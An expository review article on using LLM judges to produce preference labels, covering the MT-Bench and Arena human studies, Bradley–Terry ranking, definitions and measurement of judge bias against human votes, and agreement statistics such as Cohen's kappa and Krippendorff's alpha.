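# Human evaluation at scale as a check on LLM judges: measuring the biases in automated preference labels

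## Automated preference labels and the human studies behind them

A preference label records which of two answers to the same request won, or that they tied. People supplied nearly all such labels in the early years of chatbots, but language models now supply many of them. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge and its verdicts automated preference labels. Developers use these labels to rank models and to train new ones, since a judge is quick and costs very little. Human labels that could serve as a reference standard for checking a judge are scarcer. The two most important collections are the votes of 58 raters in a 2023 study and the votes that visitors cast on a website called Arena.

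### One comparison, from request to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that shows the whole procedure. GPT-4 judges two answers to a request about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, and the other from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. Both answers are bulleted lists that cover business cards, punctuality, gifts and table manners. The judge's prompt lists the criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and tells it not to let order or length influence the decision. It then asks for a short explanation followed by a letter for the first answer, the second, or a tie.

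When GPT-4 compared one answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna, it chose whichever came first and called it more detailed. To handle such reversals, Zheng and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie if the verdict reversed.

Han and Kim (2026) still applied this rule in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, where five recent models re-judged 4,000 comparisons under a plainer prompt that asked only which response better served the user's request. Between 12% and 22% of the comparisons ended as ties, depending on the judge. The label that enters a dataset therefore depends on the tie rule as well as the judge's raw verdict. Other reasonable rules exist, such as showing the answers once in random order and letting the effect of position average out.

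A judge can also score one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. With many models, scoring requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But Zheng and colleagues warned that scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) asked human raters to compare pairs because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scale, while a visitor can easily say which of two answers is better.

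### From verdicts to a ranking

Pairwise verdicts show only who beat whom. To get a ranking out of them, Arena and many others fit the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a single score sᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when i's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. The odds that i beats j are e raised to the power of the difference, so the odds that i beats k are the odds that i beats j multiplied by the odds that j beats k.

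The scoring model can be checked by hand against the early win rates in Chiang and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in 68% of their battles, or odds of 2.125 to 1, which puts its score 0.754 higher. That version of GPT-4 beat Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, in 59% of theirs, for odds of 1.439 to 1 and a gap of 0.364. Under the scoring model, these two results alone imply that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Mixtral with odds of 2.125 × 1.439 ≈ 3.06 to 1, or a win rate of 75%. The observed rate over 1,192 battles was also 75%. Real leaderboards fit all the pairs at once instead of chaining results this way, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. In their fit, Han and Kim count a tie as half a win for each side.

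Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that a single score per model understates how often the better of two closely related models wins. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against common opponents imply 60.3%. The paper's proposed explanation, from choice theory, is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so votes between them depend on those details and are more one-sided. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it does change the odds between related models, which developers use to decide whether a new version beats the old one.

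### From verdicts to training data

The same formula is used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, developers first fit a reward model. This is a network that scores answers to requests, and it is trained to give the preferred answer in each labelled pair the higher score. Bakshi and colleagues note that most reward models use the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In both methods, the model learns what counts as better from the labels. If a judge favours some feature of an answer more than people do, a model trained on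 its labels will probably pick up that feature.

Human annotators wrote the preference labels at first. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of this work with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers and chooses between them, guided by a written list of principles. Lee and colleagues later took a simpler approach, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using off-the-shelf models as annotators. Yuan and colleagues had the model in training assign rewards to its own answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes this history as a general shift from human to automated evaluation. One motive is cost. Another is that people often disagree on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits how much a model can learn from their labels. Automated labelling is now widespread, but Song does not estimate what share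 of labels comes from models.

The difference in cost is easier to measure. Han and Kim spent about $157 on judging for some 60,000 responses, or roughly half a cent for each verdict checked in both orders. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for 20 questions with two votes each, or 50 cents a vote. The tasks and years differ, but a human vote cost around a hundred times as much as an LLM verdict.

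Arena, the leaderboard best known for human voting, now also uses automated labels. It trains a reward model on its visitors' votes and uses its predictions as votes on newly launched models, under a separate label, until enough human votes arrive. For models released after April 2026, the resulting scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the live scores. The reward model is not strictly an LLM judge, since it learnt from the votes themselves and follows no prompt. Arena reports that the reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than prompted frontier models do.

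### The MT-Bench study

People want to use LLM judges because they are cheap, but the usual reason for trusting them goes back to a study by Zheng and colleagues in June 2023. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant. The 58 raters were mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities. Each judged at least 20 questions drawn at random, and together they cast about 3,000 votes.

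More than one person voted on some pairs of answers, so Zheng and colleagues could also measure how often people agree with each other. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, either GPT-4 and a person or two different people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| Who is compared | Ties included (chance: 33%) | Ties left out (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
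| GPT-4 and a rater, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a rater, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
| Two raters, follow-up | 67% | 82% |

The "over 80%" figure comes from the right-hand column, for which Zheng and colleagues excluded every comparison where GPT-4 or the rater called a tie, or where GPT-4's verdict reversed when the order of the answers changed. On the first question, this cut the comparisons between GPT-4 and raters from 1,343 to 859, a drop of more than a third. With all comparisons included, GPT-4 and the raters agreed about two-thirds of the time. A sample of 3,000 votes from Arena's early weeks gave similar results, with 64% agreement with ties and 87% without.

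The model's 85% agreement with people was persuasive because the second line of the table showed that people agreed with each other only 81% of the time, which made the model look like a fair replacement for a second person. The abstract described the result as "the same level of agreement between humans". Zheng and colleagues also published the questions, votes and prompts, so other groups could copy both the method and its justification. Three years later, Bakshi and colleagues still cite the study to support the claim that strong models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

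The paper itself contains good reasons to be more careful. One is arithmetical. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees, yet a judge that picks A agrees with two raters out of three. A judge can therefore beat the human–human rate just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues accordingly give a different upper bound, the agreement between individual raters and the majority of raters, which on the first question was 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 fell short of both, and by a wide margin when ties counted. (The bound may be a little generous if each rater's own vote helped to form the majority.)

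The agreement rate also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with the raters about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better, and many comparisons were easy because the pool included LLaMA-13B. Even a high raw agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are random or systematic.

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. It may also mean that a fluent explanation sways people with weak preferences.

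### Arena's votes and what they leave out

Three thousand votes are too few to measure how a judge behaves across many kinds of request, but Arena has far more. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any request and reads answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and then sees the models' names. According to Chiang and colleagues, the site paired models of similar strength more often than others because ranking them takes more votes. Since 2025, visitors have also been able to continue after voting, with two new models that receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes in the main public release came from these later rounds.

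Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes in January 2024. By June 2026 the total was more than 82 million, according to Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Not all of those votes are on text. LMArena had earlier reported 50 million votes within months, spread over text, images, video, search and web development.

Little of this data is public. The main recent release that includes the models' answers, from LMArena (2025), has 135,634 battles among 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. This is about one in every 600 of Arena's total votes. An older public log, used by Bakshi and colleagues, has 1.8 million votes but records only the models and outcomes, not the answers. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) came with a newer, smaller dataset of 6,858 comparisons of websites built by models.

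Han and Kim reduced 135,634 battles to 65,636 by keeping only single-turn battles, the first vote in each conversation, votes that picked a winner, and texts below a length limit. They also tried keeping only English battles, but dropped that restriction because it left just three pairs of models with a hundred battles or more.

The main limitation for checking a judge, though, is the lack of repetition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that requests in the release almost never recur across pairs of models, and each battle has only one visitor's vote. Suppose seven in ten people would prefer the first of two answers. On pairs like this, a judge that always picked the majority's preference would still disagree with three voters in ten, and nothing in the data would distinguish it from a judge that was wrong three times in ten.

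Han and Kim summarise a study by Arena's own researchers in which twelve models judged 1,460 battles from 2026. Where all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or many of those voters may have picked an answer that most readers would have rejected. With only one vote per battle, neither explanation can be ruled out. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that the release has no demographic data, so the language of the request is the only way to check whether different groups of people voted differently.

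MT-Bench does have some repeated votes, but most pairs of answers there also had a single rater. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) merged all votes on the same pair, which reduced roughly 3,000 votes to 2,396 distinct comparisons.

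## What counts as bias in a judge

Bias is only one possible reason a judge and a human voter pick different answers. Either of them may have been inconsistent, people may disagree among themselves, or the judge may have failed to identify the better answer. These causes need different fixes. Collecting more verdicts, for example, averages out random inconsistency but doesn't reduce bias.

### Four reasons for a disagreement

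Noise is variation that averages out when the same judge or person repeats a judgment, so repeating the judgment tests for it. This is easy with a model. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, had three open models reason through each comparison 50 times and used the share of each verdict to estimate its probability. A judge that picked the first answer in 40 of 50 runs would have an estimated 80% chance of picking it. Repeating judgments takes more care with people, who may remember how they voted.

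Rater disagreement is the difference between people's judgments that remains however often each person repeats the judgment. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, a level of detail that only some readers want, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person.

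To detect such splits, a study needs several votes on the same pair, including repeat votes from at least some of the raters. If seven in ten votes go to answer A, three people in ten may firmly prefer B, or everyone may lean towards A but vote for B three times in ten. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, shows that one label per rater cannot separate the two cases, because the spread of the labels is the sum of the differences between people and the noise within each person.

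A judge lacks ability when it misses differences in quality that people can see, without leaning either way. Researchers can test for a lean by giving the judge pairs with a clear winner and checking whether its errors cluster on some feature. *Judging the Judges* (2024) separates ability from leaning for judges that mark single answers right or wrong. It assumes that a judge marks an answer accurately with some probability and otherwise guesses, with a fixed chance of guessing "correct". The probability of marking accurately was almost the same for JudgeLM-7B (0.68) and Llama 2 70B (0.66), but their chances of guessing "correct" were 0.19 and 0.99. Under these assumptions, JudgeLM would accept about 6% of wrong answers and reject 26% of right ones, while Llama 2 would accept 34% of wrong answers and reject fewer than 1% of right ones.

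Llama 2's leniency is a simple kind of bias, a constant leaning towards one verdict. Other biases depend on a feature of the answers. If a judge picks bulleted answers over plain ones much more often than people do, on pairs that are otherwise alike, it is biased towards bullets. A judge has this kind of bias if its disagreements with human votes correlate with the feature.

A judge's consistent harshness or leniency does the most harm when answers are scored individually. When two answers are compared, it affects both and largely cancels out. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured judges' severity in scoring essays as the gap between a judge's average score and the average score of two trained raters. It also reports the gap between the two raters, which helps put a judge's severity in proportion, because a judge slightly harsher than one rater may be no harsher than the other. Correcting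 for severity did not demonstrably change which judges matched the raters best.

A single agreement figure does not separate noise from bias. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Skewed Score* using simulated scores in which human graders were consistently more generous than automated ones. A standard agreement statistic was below zero, which suggested that the graders had little in common. When the researchers removed each grader's constant tendency to score high or low and recalculated, agreement was much higher, so most of the disagreement had come from bias.

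### Bias as a difference between weights

A simple model makes the definition precise. Suppose that answer A is better than answer B by an amount q, and that it exceeds B on some feature, such as length, by an amount x. The log-odds that a person picks A (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

log-odds(person picks A) = q + h·x

where h is the weight people give to the feature. Without the last term this is the Bradley–Terry model. The judge has its own weight, j, and an order term, o, which helps A when A comes first and hurts it when A comes second:

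log-odds(judge picks A) = q + j·x ± o

The judge's bias on the feature is j − h.

Suppose x is the difference in length in hundreds of words, and people's weight on it is 0.3. Between two answers of equal quality, they pick the one that is 100 words longer 57% of the time. A judge with a weight of 0.3 does the same, so it has no length bias relative to people, even though it favors longer answers. A judge with a weight of 0.5 picks the longer answer 62% of the time and has a bias of 0.2. A judge with a weight of 0.1 is biased against length, although it still picks the longer answer slightly more than half the time. Reducing this last judge's weight to zero would move it further from people. Maia Polo and colleagues also warn that if people and judges both value a feature, removing its influence on the judge can increase the gap between them.

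Many studies define bias without measuring how much weight people give to the same feature. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) ran each judge before and after introducing a possible source of bias, such as telling it that an answer was a refined version of an earlier one, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines bias as the shift in a judge's scores after small changes to the scoring prompt. These tests measure the judge's sensitivity to a change, which is enough when everyone agrees that the change should make no difference, as with the order of two answers. But people also give weight to length and formatting, so bias on those features is the judge's weight minus the human weight, and a test of the judge alone measures only the first.

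When there are several features, each has a human weight and a judge's weight. Either weight may vary by task, since the same reader can want a short answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice. Features can also interact, for instance if headings raise a judge's score only in long answers. Several judges may share biases, in which case a vote among them won't reduce those biases much. A judge's bias structure is this whole pattern, and a single average length bias can hide most of it.

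### Finding a bias when quality is unobserved

Nobody observes q directly. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so if a judge tends to pick them, its verdicts alone don't show whether it favours length or recognises better answers.

One solution is to use human votes in place of quality. In the model, people respond to q + h·x and the judge to q + j·x, so subtracting one from the other leaves the bias. Maia Polo and colleagues do this with a method called Bridge. They convert the judge's verdict probabilities into log-odds, use these to predict the human votes, and check whether adding a feature such as length improves the prediction. If the judge gives length the same weight as people do, its log-odds already account for length and the extra term does not improve the prediction. If people choose long answers more often than the judge's log-odds imply, the judge gives length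 too little weight.

The method works on existing votes, but it finds associations rather than causes. Long answers may differ from short ones in ways that no listed feature captures. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that omitted features can distort the estimated weights.

A judge's lack of ability can also distort estimates of its bias. Suppose a judge gives length the same weight as humans do, 0.3, but its errors about quality are as large as the real differences in quality, and length and quality are unrelated. The regression will then give the judge's log-odds only about half their proper weight. Because the discounted log-odds no longer fully account for people's preference for length, length will help predict the human votes. The judge will appear to have a bias of roughly −0.15 against length, although its true bias is zero.

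An experiment avoids this problem by holding quality fixed. Researchers take an answer, make a second version that differs only in the feature, and compare both versions with the same opponent. The judge probably makes the same errors about the underlying answer both times, so they cancel. People also have to vote on both versions, or the experiment measures j and not j − h. Reversing the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, but it is hard to add 100 words to an answer without making it more informative or more tedious.

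### The scale problem

So far the model has assumed that people and the judge respond to quality equally strongly. But logistic weights also depend on how noisy a rater is. Someone who votes almost at random has weights close to zero on everything, quality included. If the judge's verdicts are k times as sharp as people's, the model becomes

log-odds(judge picks A) = k × (q + j·x ± o)

and a regression on the judge's verdicts estimates k·j when the study wants j.

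If a judge has exactly the human taste for length, 0.3, but its verdicts are twice as sharp, its estimated length weight is 0.6. The extra 0.3 looks like a length bias, yet once the order term averages out, the judge favours the same answer as people do on every pair, only more strongly. This situation is probably common, because many judges give nearly the same verdict on every run, while a set of human votes mixes people with different tastes.

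The sociologist Allison (1999) warned in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* that the weights in a logit model mix the effect of a variable with the amount of unexplained variation in a group. His example was the promotion of male and female biochemists to associate professor. According to a handout by Williams (2024), the weight on duration (1.91 for men and 1.41 for women) and the intercept were both about three-quarters as large for women. More unexplained variation among the women could produce this pattern even if duration mattered just as much for them. Hoetker notes that comparing the raw weights of two groups can show a difference that doesn't exist, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

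One remedy is to estimate k and divide by it. Bridge includes such a factor to link the judge's log-odds to the human ones. A study can also compare how much extra length makes up for a given loss of quality, for people and for the judge. In the example, the judge has a weight of 2 on quality and 0.6 on length, and people have 1 and 0.3, so the ratio is the same. To make this comparison concrete, an experiment could plant a known factual error in one answer and measure how many extra words offset it for each.

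Mood (2017) favours a different remedy, reporting effects as changes in probability. In the example, 100 extra words raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57% with people and to 65% with the judge. These numbers are easy to understand and describe the labels that will enter a dataset. But they also reflect the judge's sharpness, so they don't show whether its tastes differ from people's. It makes sense to report both kinds of figure.

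The scale problem affects how to read Bridge's own results. On 5,000 Arena comparisons, all six judges gave less weight than people to length and creativity, and more to bold text. With standardised features, the differences in weight were −0.54, −0.32 and 0.25 for GPT-4.1, and −2.05, −1.27 and 0.74 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, three to four times as large. Each difference is measured on the judge's own scale and equals k × (j − h) in the notation used here, so a larger k would enlarge all three together. The smaller model may therefore have much the same biases as the larger one.

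Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that LLM judges favour brevity more than people do, contrary to the usual view that judges favour long answers. They may be right, but a judge that often misreads quality would also appear to undervalue length, as explained earlier. They found no significant differences between judges and people on technical requests, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

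### Separating the components in practice

The order term is the easiest component to isolate, but this requires testing both orders, because a single order can't separate the judge's preference from the order effect. Suppose a judge picks answer A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, is the judge's preference without the order effect and corresponds to a 79% chance of picking A. Half their difference, 0.90, is the order term. With two equally good answers, it would make the judge pick the first one 71% of the time.

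*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into a statistical model that also estimates how often people see a pair as tied and how each human rater tends to misreport. The paper proves that the model needs data that include both orders of each pair and give raters the option to call a tie. If raters must choose, a 50–50 split can mean that nobody has a preference or that half the raters strongly prefer each answer.

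In a simulation with 1,000 pairs, BayesJudge estimated an order term of 0.01 for an unbiased judge and 1.40 for a biased one. On the paper's scale, 1.40 means the judge picks the first of two equal answers in 94% of its decided verdicts. Zhang and colleagues also applied the model to SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised the model's accuracy in predicting an expert's withheld labels from 44% to 65%, but lowered it for crowdworkers from 69% to 42%. The same verdicts can look informative or misleading depending on which people serve as the reference standard. Order is the only judge bias in the model, so a bias toward longer answers would distort its other estimates.

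Lail's method separates rater disagreement from a judge's error in predicting how people vote. The judge predicts the whole distribution of human labels for an item, and a regression then uses the labels already collected to estimate how far to trust the prediction. Lail tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with different known biases. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, received descriptions that ranged from uninformative to nearly complete and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. Individual rolls stood in for human labels, and the evenness of a die corresponded to disagreement among raters. Collecting more labels can reduce the judge's error about a die but not this disagreement.

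Each estimate tracked its intended target. The estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with the judge's error. For the estimate of ignorance, these correlations were 0.08 and 0.66. As Lail revealed more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated disagreement barely changed. The judge's stated confidence could not replace either estimate. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when the judge's predictions were almost perfect.

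Lail then used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The judge's predicted distributions differed from the human ones by about three times as much as two random halves of the raters differed from each other. Its stated confidence again averaged above 90. Using the ignorance estimate to choose which items needed more labels worked better than using the judge's total uncertainty, but no better than choosing the items with the fewest labels. The test on real people therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can recognise unfamiliar items. It also does not measure bias, because it estimates how wrong the judge is on an item but does not identify which features cause the error.

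*Diverging Preferences* examines why human raters disagree. The study used MultiPref, with four votes on each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five ratings on each of about 12,000. Raters disagreed about the winner in 39% and 24% of pairs respectively, leaving out pairs where all the preferences were slight. Three of the authors read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, and outright errors in 14% and 24%. The paper concludes that most disagreement reflects taste rather than noise. That seems plausible, but the authors inferred the causes from reading the answers. They didn't ask the original raters to vote again, which would have tested the conclusion directly.

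In the same study, an LLM judge declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people, almost the same as the 73% on pairs where people agreed. It also declared a winner in 43% of the pairs that most people called a tie. This alone isn't a bias in the sense used here, because some people agree with the judge whichever answer it picks. It becomes one if the judge's choices follow a feature of the answers more closely than the human votes do. When people were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. The size of the bias depends on how the human votes split on those pairs, but such a lopsided result suggests that the judge applies a single policy to refusals, while people differ on how to treat them.

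### Are people a suitable standard?

All these methods treat human judgments as the reference, and some researchers object to that. Between them, they argue that many votes express no real preference, and that when people do have preferences, they sometimes reward features that don't make an answer better. They also argue that human labels are unnecessary if researchers can assess a judge by its own consistency.

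Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the first of these claims in *Position*. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They compared 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair scored by the same person, and in 20% of the pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

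Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency can change group verdicts. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. They take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes results in one direction. But a simpler explanation may be that someone who gives almost every prompt a high score has little room to be inconsistent.

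This evidence doesn't fully support the objection, because it comes from scores on a 100-point scale. People can drift in how they use the numbers without changing their minds about which of two answers is better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Random votes still make a study less precise, and they shrink the human weights, which makes the scale problem worse. Repeating some comparisons shows how serious this is. Votes that depend on wording are harder to deal with because they don't average out. One PluriHarms rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

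The best evidence for the second claim comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they then used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently rewarded the presence of a citation and seldom checked what the cited page said.

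Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons, and the support labels depend on a model's reading of the pages. The votes were not random, since experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time on a sample of 100, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the two weights are so close that it would be unwise to treat these votes as a measure of factual support.

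*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) backs the third claim with an alternative, a test called SAGE that uses no human labels. For each of 650 questions, a judge compares every pair among six answers, in both orders. SAGE counts how often the verdict changes with the order, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different strength, and on 25% when all six came from the same model. A full run takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7.

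Feng and colleagues also report inconsistency rates for people of 14.5% on the easier set and 33.2% on the harder one, and conclude that human annotation is an unreliable standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people. If one rater prefers the detailed answer and another the brief one, the pair counts as inconsistent even though neither would change their vote. These figures combine noise with rater disagreement, so they aren't comparable with the figures for a single model.

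A consistency test also can't detect the kind of bias that matters most here. A judge that always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE, because its verdicts don't change with the order of the answers and its rankings are always consistent. Feng and colleagues did find that models with better SAGE scores made fewer errors on two benchmarks with labelled answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9 across thirteen models. This suggests that more capable models tend to be more consistent. It doesn't show that a consistent judge weighs the features of an answer as people do, and the validation itself relied on labels from outside the test.

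A general reply to the objection is that bias is always relative to a stated standard. Maia Polo and colleagues say that Bridge can use individual votes, a consensus of several raters or some other reference. This reply works better against the objection that people prefer the wrong things. It doesn't help if the votes are close to random, because then there is no stable standard to measure bias against.

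Suppose a question has two answers, a correct one that cites a single supporting page and a wrong one that cites five pages unrelated to its claims. Most voters choose the wrong answer, while a judge that reads the sources chooses the correct one. Suppose also that voters give irrelevant citations a weight of 0.27, as in Search Arena, and that the judge gives them a weight of zero on the same scale. The judge then has a bias of −0.27 relative to the voters. If the standard is instead factual support, under which irrelevant citations should have zero weight, the judge has no bias and the voters have a bias of 0.27.

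Both results are correct. The first helps a company predict how its model will do on a leaderboard of human votes, while the second matters more to a developer who wants an accurate search assistant. The definition still applies here, but it means that a biased judge is not necessarily a worse one. A study that collected only preferences would show that the judge disagreed with the voters, but not that the judge was right. For that, it would also need fact-checked labels on some of the pairs, much as Miroyan and colleagues recommend measuring factuality alongside preference. Without those labels, a developer might adjust the judge to match the voters and so train models to add citations that don't support their claims.

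## Measuring agreement between judges and people

Most papers report how closely a judge matches the reference standard as a single number, usually the share of comparisons on which the judge and a person gave the same verdict. That number depends heavily on how the study treats ties and how evenly the labels are spread. Two judges with the same score can also have very different biases.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

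Suppose a person and an LLM judge compare the same 200 pairs of answers. The person sometimes calls a tie, but the judge always picks a winner.

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 64 | 11 | 75 |
| Person picks B | 11 | 64 | 75 |
| Person calls a tie | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The judge and the person give the same verdict on 128 of 200 comparisons, so percent agreement is 64%. Without the 50 comparisons that the person called ties, agreement is 128 out of 150, or 85%.

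A judge that ignored the answers and guessed would still agree with the person some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own shares of each label but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 150 comparisons without ties, each rater picks A half the time, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.853 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.71. On all 200 comparisons, pₑ is 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375, and kappa is (0.64 − 0.375) / 0.625 = 0.42.

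Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected after pooling both raters' labels and reassigning them at random. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can give some disagreements more weight than others. On the 200 comparisons, alpha is 0.40 if every mismatch counts the same. If a tie counts as halfway between the two wins and the penalty grows with the square of the distance, a mismatch between a tie and a win counts a quarter as much as one between opposite wins, and alpha rises to 0.61.

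Skewed labels have a larger effect. Suppose A is now the newer of two models and B the older, and the person and the judge each prefer A in 180 of 200 comparisons. They agree on A 165 times and on B 5 times, so raw agreement is again 85%. But chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.17, and alpha is the same to two decimals. The low value is informative here, because the judge chose B in only 5 of the 20 comparisons where the person did.

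But kappa also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the study shuffled the answers and let A mean "shown first", each rater would pick A about half the time, and the same verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. A kappa for pairwise comparisons is hard to interpret without knowing what A and B stand for.

### An audit of 21 judges

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that had human votes; JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer.

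Kappa can fail badly on skewed labels, as it does on RewardBench. The standard loading script always puts the chosen answer first, so the correct label is always A. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and every judge gets a kappa of zero, however good it is. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

The paper's main finding is that the judges on MT-Bench matched the human label 79–85% of the time but had kappas of only 0.38–0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap of 34 to 41 points "kappa deflation" and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

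Agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common labels and 0.78 with three, which is the baseline the paper assumes. It would give a kappa of 0.48 only if chance agreement were 71%. With two labels, that would require both raters to favor the same label, each choosing it about 82% of the time.

Ties are a more likely explanation. Norman and colleagues leave out comparisons that people called ties when they compute percent agreement, but they apparently keep them when they compute kappa. The judge in the first table would show the same pattern, with 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. The other two benchmarks can be used to check this explanation because their labels include no ties. With two balanced labels, kappa is 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the observed agreement, so the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the share of comparisons on which the judge disagrees with people.

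| Benchmark | Ties among the human labels | Expected gap (points) | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | No | 9 | 10 |
| JudgeBench | No | 21 | 24 |
| MT-Bench | Yes | 17 | 39 |

These are averages over the 21 judges. The formula comes close on the two benchmarks without ties but is off by more than 20 points on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, in the mistaken belief that balance raises chance agreement rather than lowering it.

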